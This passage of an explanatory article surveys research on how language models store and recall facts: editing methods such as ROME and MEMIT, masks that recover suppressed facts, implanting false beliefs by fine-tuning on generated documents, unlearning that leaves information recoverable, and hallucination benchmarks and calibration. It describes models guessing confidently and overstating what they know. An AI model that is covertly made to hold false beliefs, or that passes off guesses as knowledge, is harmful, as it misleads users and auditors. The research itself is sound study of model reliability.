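The way these methods work makes this likely. A model that reads from left to right processes "Darrieux" before "is" or "is not". The edit takes effect at the name, so it adds the same vector in both cases, and only later processing can account for the "not". The same must be true of any original fact that the model looks up at the name, but an edit may promote its answer too strongly for later layers to cancel.

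For the true-or-false test, Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so every success is a change of judgement. In Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT made the model produce the new answer for 93.4% of Multi-CounterFact edits, but the model changed its judgement to true for only 37.3% of the remaining statements. This fits what Elhelo and colleagues found about question formats. If a model uses different weights to complete a sentence and to judge one, an edit designed for completion may not change the weights it uses for judging. The model had also received 2,000 edits by then, so general damage to the model may explain some of the drop.

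### Recovering the old answer

If an edit only pushes a new answer very hard, the old one should still be there underneath. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found evidence of both. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, but after ROME edits it gave the new answers 0.87. To look for the old answers, they did the following:

1. Make 3,000 separate ROME edits, and keep the edited matrix from each.
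2. Train a single mask that sets the same small share of weights to zero in all these matrices. Reward it for making the old answer more probable than the new one and for keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.
3. Make 1,700 edits to facts that played no part in training the mask.
4. Apply the mask to each of these edits, and check which answer the model prefers.

| Model | Share of the edited layer's weights set to zero | Old answer beats new | Original top answer returns |
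|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in fewer than 2% of cases. A similar mask reversed 70% to 78% of unseen MEMIT edits.

It is unsurprising that an edit can be undone, because ROME adds one matrix to another, and subtracting it restores the original model exactly. Zeroing the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits. The mask is informative because it is the same for every fact. It cannot supply the answer about a subject that was absent from its training, so that answer must come from weights that the edit left usable. The mask also did more than learn which answers are common for each relation, since it still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama on ten relations that it had not been trained on.

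These results suggest that ROME usually suppresses the old fact instead of erasing it. Holmov and colleagues propose that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal and later attention heads pick up too much of it, which keeps the original fact from reaching the output. When they measured what each part of the model added to the answer's score, they found that the edits had greatly increased the contribution of attention in later layers, and that the mask removed most of that increase. The contribution of the later MLPs changed much less.

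They also applied the mask while making new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs these particular weights. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer weights available. The evidence that old facts survive is stronger than the evidence about how the edit hides them.

Suppression would explain several of the earlier results. An edit can work at many layers because it only has to outweigh the original fact, wherever that fact is stored. It doesn't change the model's answers about the fact's consequences because the model can still reach the old fact by routes that the edit doesn't block. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have more than one route through the layers, and if that is right, rewriting one layer could hardly block them all.

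### Changing facts by training on documents

Researchers can also implant a false fact without choosing where in the model to edit, by generating many documents that take the fact for granted, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum posts, and fine-tuning the model on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues compared how deeply models believe facts implanted by this method, by prompting and by ROME-style editing.

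The researchers tested whether the model applied the implanted fact more generally by asking questions that never mention it but whose answers depend on it, including rough estimates that require several steps of reasoning. They tested whether the model would stand by the fact when challenged by having it examine its own claim critically, or by telling it the claim was false and arguing with it. They also used probes to check whether the implanted fact looked like a true statement in the model's hidden states.

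Facts implanted by prompting or targeted edits tended to be shallow. Those implanted through documents often behaved much like knowledge from ordinary training, and the models kept to them when challenged. But implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were more fragile, and probes could distinguish them from real knowledge.

This result counts against the idea that a model's facts are skin deep by nature. The same kind of model that repeats an edited fact by rote can reason from a false fact and defend it if it has been trained on enough varied text containing that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with biographies and O'Neill and colleagues' results with invented metals support the same conclusion. But the method adjusts weights throughout the model, so its success doesn't show where a fact is stored. It also doesn't show that the old fact is gone, since the models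 that Davidson and colleagues trained on changed facts still judged the old ones correct.

Removing a fact is a harder test than replacing it. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private information from a model, using methods called unlearning. Asking the model about the information afterwards can't confirm that it is gone, because the model may still store it and have only stopped giving the answer.

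Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a stricter check. They took facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and asked it about the others, which nobody could work out from the ones in the fine-tuning. If the information were gone, the model should do no better on these than by guessing. For the methods they tested, fine-tuning recovered most of the information. As with the mask, the recovery procedure did not contain the missing answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

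### The case against editing and what it leaves open

The broadest objection to editing comes from *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (Pinter and Elhadad, 2023), which rejects it as a way of keeping models accurate, however good any one method becomes. Wikidata listed over 107 million notable items in October 2023, and facts about them change every day. Nobody could keep up by editing facts one by one, and anyone who chose which facts were important enough to correct would bias the model towards those subjects. An edit may also change rarely mentioned facts by accident, and tests for side effects are unlikely to include them.

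Pinter and Elhadad also doubt that any method could fully solve the problem of ripple effects, because working out everything that should change after one update is computationally very hard even for systems built on explicit logic. And some questions can't be fixed by inserting a better answer. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question. They prefer systems that keep facts in an outside source, where someone can update them and users can see where an answer came from.

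Later evidence mostly supports them. Even thousands of edits at once are few compared with 107 million items, and a single edit can do wide damage. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, one ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to over 21 million in the worst case they list. MEMIT barely changed perplexity in the same model.

The failures of editing don't support Pinter and Elhadad's broader claim that language models are unsuitable as stores of facts. A model learns an ordinary fact from many texts, with small adjustments in every layer, whereas ROME writes one vector into one layer to make the model produce one word. If the edited model can't handle the new fact's consequences or negation, the editing method may be entirely to blame. Pinter and Elhadad accept editing as a tool for studying how models work, and a failed edit can be as useful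 for that as a successful one.

After the Harry Potter edit, for example, Llama could still get from Harry to Hogwarts in 79 indirect ways, through facts about his house, his teachers and his lessons. If it had known only the sentence "Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts", changing that sentence would have been enough to remove the fact. This looks more like connected knowledge than a single memorised sentence. But the experiment doesn't rule out that Llama memorised each association separately, since the others would also survive an edit to one of them.

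## What a user or auditor can check

Tracing, probing and editing require a model's weights, but the strongest models run on their developers' servers. Users see only the answers, and outside auditors can usually send thousands of questions but can't examine the model's internals. When a model names the club where a band first played, a recalled fact and a guess look the same. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination, and its wording may give no sign of the problem.

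### How often current models are wrong

An auditor can measure a model's reliability by asking it many questions with known answers, without letting it search the web. The most current results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. If $C$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly and $W$ the share it answers wrongly, the test's two main scores besides accuracy are

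$$\text{net score} = 100\,(C - W), \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{1 - C}$$

On the remaining questions, the model declines to answer or is only partly right. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, with no penalty for declining.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67. At its highest effort setting, it answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57%. Excluding the 9% it declined or partly answered, it got about 13% wrong. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

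Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each on certain settings. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, was next at 8%. A model that small can't store most of the answers, so it must decline nearly all the questions it can't answer. A low hallucination rate shows that a model seldom guesses wrongly when it lacks an answer, but it is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

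Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current questions are harder, so comparing the two sets of scores understates the improvement. Developers don't seem to have trained their models on the published questions, since net scores on public and private questions differed by just 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

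SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, shows how much the handling of "I don't know" can matter. Google, which built it from an earlier OpenAI test, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It uses their harmonic mean, called F1. If a model attempts a share $A$ of the questions, this simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{1 + A}$$

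A model that answers every question and gets half right scores 50%. If it gets the same half right but declines the rest, it scores 67%.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* uses the same questions but reports only the share answered correctly, so declining counts the same as a wrong answer. With no further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku could therefore have scored at most 18%, even if it was able to answer more questions correctly. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a better measure of what a model can produce, but they don't show whether it would warn a user that it was guessing.

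Longer answers are harder to get right. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions for *HALLUHARD* about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model added follow-up questions, and the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. For the first three subjects, an automated judge split the answers into single claims and looked up the cited sources, reading them in full where necessary. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, it looked for invented packages and functions instead.

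Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the rate is stricter than a plain error rate. An answer of "I don't know" contains no claim to check, so it isn't counted.

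### Why some errors are expected

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain why models guess. Their argument has two parts, one about the first stage of training and one about tests.

The first part compares writing true statements with recognising them. If a model reliably gave true statements higher probabilities than false ones, anyone could use those probabilities to sort true from false. So a model that can't sort statements of some kind can't be good at generating them either. Leaving out some correction terms, Kalai and colleagues proved that

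$$\text{error rate in generating} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from similar facts, just as nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear exactly once, the sample probably missed many others. They conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

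This result applies to models that have only been through the first stage of training, give probabilities that match the training text well, and don't decline to answer. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. The theory also concerns facts that the training text hardly covers, whereas Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures mostly involve facts they have stored but can't recall.

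The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

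$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The expected score of a guess is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is three points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average.

The same reasoning shows what the current scores reward:

| Score | Effect of "I don't know" | A guess helps if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
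| Artificial Analysis, net score | Scores 0, while an error scores −1 | above 50% |
| Google, F1 | Costs less than an error | above half the current F1 score |
| Epoch AI, accuracy | Same as an error | above zero |
| Fan and colleagues, hallucination rate | Leaves the rate unchanged | above the share of claims that are already supported |

A model with an F1 score of 60% would raise its expected score by guessing whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right, a rule few users would want a doctor or lawyer to follow.

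### Fluency and trust

These tests give average error rates, but a user has to judge one answer at a time. Fluent writing may make that harder. Readers might rate a fluent but inaccurate chatbot as highly as an accurate but curt one. If so, user ratings are a poor measure of accuracy, and developers who train models on them may be rewarding style.

In experiments, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot made people less wary of machine advice, even when its information was badly wrong (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warmer chatbot led more people to agree with its incorrect answers. Participants had fact-checking tools, but while some always checked, others never did.

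AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an experiment in which access to advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. Accuracy could hardly have fallen that far unless much of the advice was wrong, so the experiment shows how people handle bad advice rather than how AI usually affects their accuracy.

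In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations led people to rate hallucinated text as less accurate but did not significantly change their ratings of genuine text. This suggests that readers can spot some errors when they have a reason to look for them.

Checking the facts properly takes much longer. To test their automated judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check ten answers about research papers, containing just over 120 claims. The work took about ten hours because the postgraduates had to understand each paper before they could tell whether it supported a claim. They agreed with each other on whether the paper supported the claim 92.5% of the time, and the automated judge agreed with their joint verdicts 87.9% of the time. Few users will spend an hour checking one answer, so automated checking is probably the only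 kind that can handle the number of answers chatbots produce.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A cheaper method is to ask for a confidence level with each answer. This helps only if the levels mean something. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Suppose that three models each answer 20 questions and get 15 right:

| Model | Confidence | Correct | Average error in confidence | AUROC |
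|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on ten answers, 60% on ten | 9 and 6 | 0 points | 0.70 |
| B | 75% on every answer | 15 | 0 points | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on every answer | 15 | 20 points | 0.50 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A helps a user decide which answers to check. Their AUROC scores, which count ties as half, show this difference. So a user needs calibrated confidence levels that also differ between right and wrong answers.

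In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, and used it to have models evaluate their own answers. Models did this better when they first saw several of their own attempts at the question. Haller and colleagues later used P(True) on prepared statements.

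Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predictions carried over partly to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there. Further training can also worsen calibration. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training and much less so after later stages.

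Models can also be wrong about how recent their knowledge is. This matters when testing a model's forecasts on past events, because a model that has stored last year's share prices will seem to predict them well. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. One question asked for US inflation in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In one version the model only had to pick a number, while in another each number appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess.

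A model can often do well on such questions by repeating last month's figure, so Qian and colleagues measured accuracy only on numerical questions where this strategy fails. They also gave interest rate rises, cuts and holds equal weight, since rates stayed the same in 78% of months. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 answered 76% of them correctly but chose an "I know" option for only 38% of all the facts. When it chose "I don't know", its best answer in the plain version was still right 61% of the time.

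Guessing explains some of this apparent underclaiming. Guessing alone gives 27% accuracy, so a model that had about 67% of the answers stored and guessed the rest would score 76%. A model might also have stored the inflation figures for May and July and estimated June's from them, and "I don't know" is then a fair description. A person who was 70% sure might choose it too. The test allowed only yes or no, so it can't distinguish poor self-knowledge from a high standard for claiming to know.

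Llama 3.3 70B made the more worrying error of overstating its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept choosing "I know" options at a high rate until early 2023. Its developer gives its training cutoff as December 2023. Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date didn't help either. For GPT-5, the instruction cut the share of answers marked as already known from 39% to 1% but left accuracy almost unchanged. An auditor can find where a model's knowledge ends more reliably by testing it on dated facts than by asking it.

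A user can also ask the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated how evenly the answers were spread across the groups:

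$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the probability in group $k$. $H$ is zero if all answers agree and grows as they diverge. The method detects arbitrary guesses but misses an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training text.

### Signals for familiar names

Models have internal signals that affect whether they answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search Google's Gemma 2 models for such signals. Some of the units they found responded to the names of well-known athletes, films, cities and songs, and others to names the model did not recognise. Artificially activating an "unknown" unit made the model decline questions about famous subjects, while activating a "known" unit made it invent details about obscure ones. The researchers found these units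 in the version of the model without chat training, so chat training probably put an existing signal to a new use.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that promote declining to answer is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this group, and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those other features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

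The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The model evidently recognised his name but could not recall one of his papers, and recognising the name was enough to switch off its tendency to decline. A signal that a subject is familiar is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can recall a particular fact about it. This helps explain why a hallucination about a well-known person can sound so assured.

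In a 2026 experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's internal states contained information that its behaviour hardly reflected. The experiment used 2,338 ordinary trivia questions and 1,031 questions with no definite answer, such as hypothetical ones and predictions about the future. A linear probe told the two kinds apart with 97.4% accuracy (weighting each kind equally), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

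That gap doesn't show that the model ignored its own knowledge, because the two kinds of question came from different sources and the probe may have detected their style or subject. Answering a hypothetical question also isn't necessarily a mistake. The model declined 27% of the answerable questions, a slightly higher share than of the unanswerable ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether an answer existed. As with truth probes, a developer could use such a signal to warn users, but only after showing that it detects missing facts and not just unusual questions.

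### Tracing an answer back to the training text

People often judge a claim by asking where it came from. For a few models with public training data, a tool called OLMoTrace can offer a partial answer. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops the OLMo models, released it in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Find the stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in its training text.
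2. Keep the longest and most distinctive ones, so that phrases like "in the middle of the" drop out.
3. Retrieve training documents that contain them.
4. Rank the documents by how closely they match the whole answer, and show them next to it.

The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds. A user can then read the documents it finds and may discover, for example, that a confident claim matches a joke on a forum. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the fact there. The model may have learned it from hundreds of other documents that state it in different words. The matching words may also be a common expression that the model would have produced anyway. If the search finds no match, that doesn't prove the model made something up, since models can learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it.

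Influence methods look for causes instead of matching words. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to lower the loss on document $z$, the loss on an answer $q$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(q)$$

Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, a list of how much the loss would change as each weight changes. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document makes the answer more likely.

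In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google applied a refined version of this idea to a model with 8 billion weights and a training text of 160 billion tokens. To check a result, they trained the model for one more step on a document and measured how much the probability of the fact rose. The documents their method found raised it more than those found by an ordinary text search, but the text search was better at finding documents that stated the fact.

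Many influential documents did not contain the fact. Some strengthened a general expectation, such as which answers are common for a given relation. A document about other people born in Rome might make a model more likely to answer "Rome" when asked about someone's birthplace, even though it isn't evidence of where that person was born. As models grew and trained on more text, the documents that influenced an answer more often supported it.

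The formula describes a document's effect in one small step from the finished model, and the document's effect over the whole of training may differ. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the document, but this is far too expensive for a large model and could still mislead. If a thousand pages state a fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so no single page would count as the source. Outsiders can't use either kind of tool on most commercial models, because both need the training text and influence methods also need the weights.

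### Keeping facts in a separate store

Some developers try to avoid the problem by keeping facts outside the main weights. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Linxi Zhao and colleagues at Cornell University trained small models to look facts up in a database. They marked the facts in the training text and added a database query before each one. In a passage about Oasis, for example, the query might be for the venue of the band's first gig, and the database would return "the Boardwalk". During training they left the returned words out of the loss. This taught the model when to query the database and what to look up, but did not directly reward it for memorising the answer.

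When the trained model writes, it produces the query, and an ordinary program fetches the value and inserts it into the text. Zhao and colleagues report that their models were competitive with much larger ones on factual tests, and that deleting an entry from the database removed the fact without retraining. A person can read the row for Oasis in this database and correct it, as the 2019 comparison of language models to knowledge bases had suggested would be possible. The model can still produce the wrong query or write a false sentence around the right value. It may also have memorised a fact that nobody marked in the training text.

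Engram, which DeepSeek published in January 2026, adds separate storage to a transformer in the form of large tables of vectors. The model uses the last two or three tokens, such as those in "Princess of Wales", to calculate which rows to fetch, and a small gate controls how much of their content enters the residual stream. The early layers then don't have to assemble the meaning of a familiar phrase. With the tables switched off, a trained model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but up to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of the loss may come from disrupting a model that was trained with the tables, but the difference between the tasks suggests that much of its factual recall depends on them.

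Engram makes storage more efficient without making it much easier to inspect. An auditor can work out exactly which rows of its lookup tables a phrase uses, and no one can locate a fact that precisely in an ordinary MLP. But each row contains numbers learned in training, not a statement that a person can read. Different phrases can also share a row, so changing a row to correct one fact could affect unrelated text.

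Web search gives users a store that they can read but usually cannot correct. But the model still puts what it finds into its own words. In tests by Fan and colleagues, models with web search often cited a real source and then added details that the source did not contain. The limited-memory design avoids that error for the values it looks up, because a program copies them into the text unchanged.
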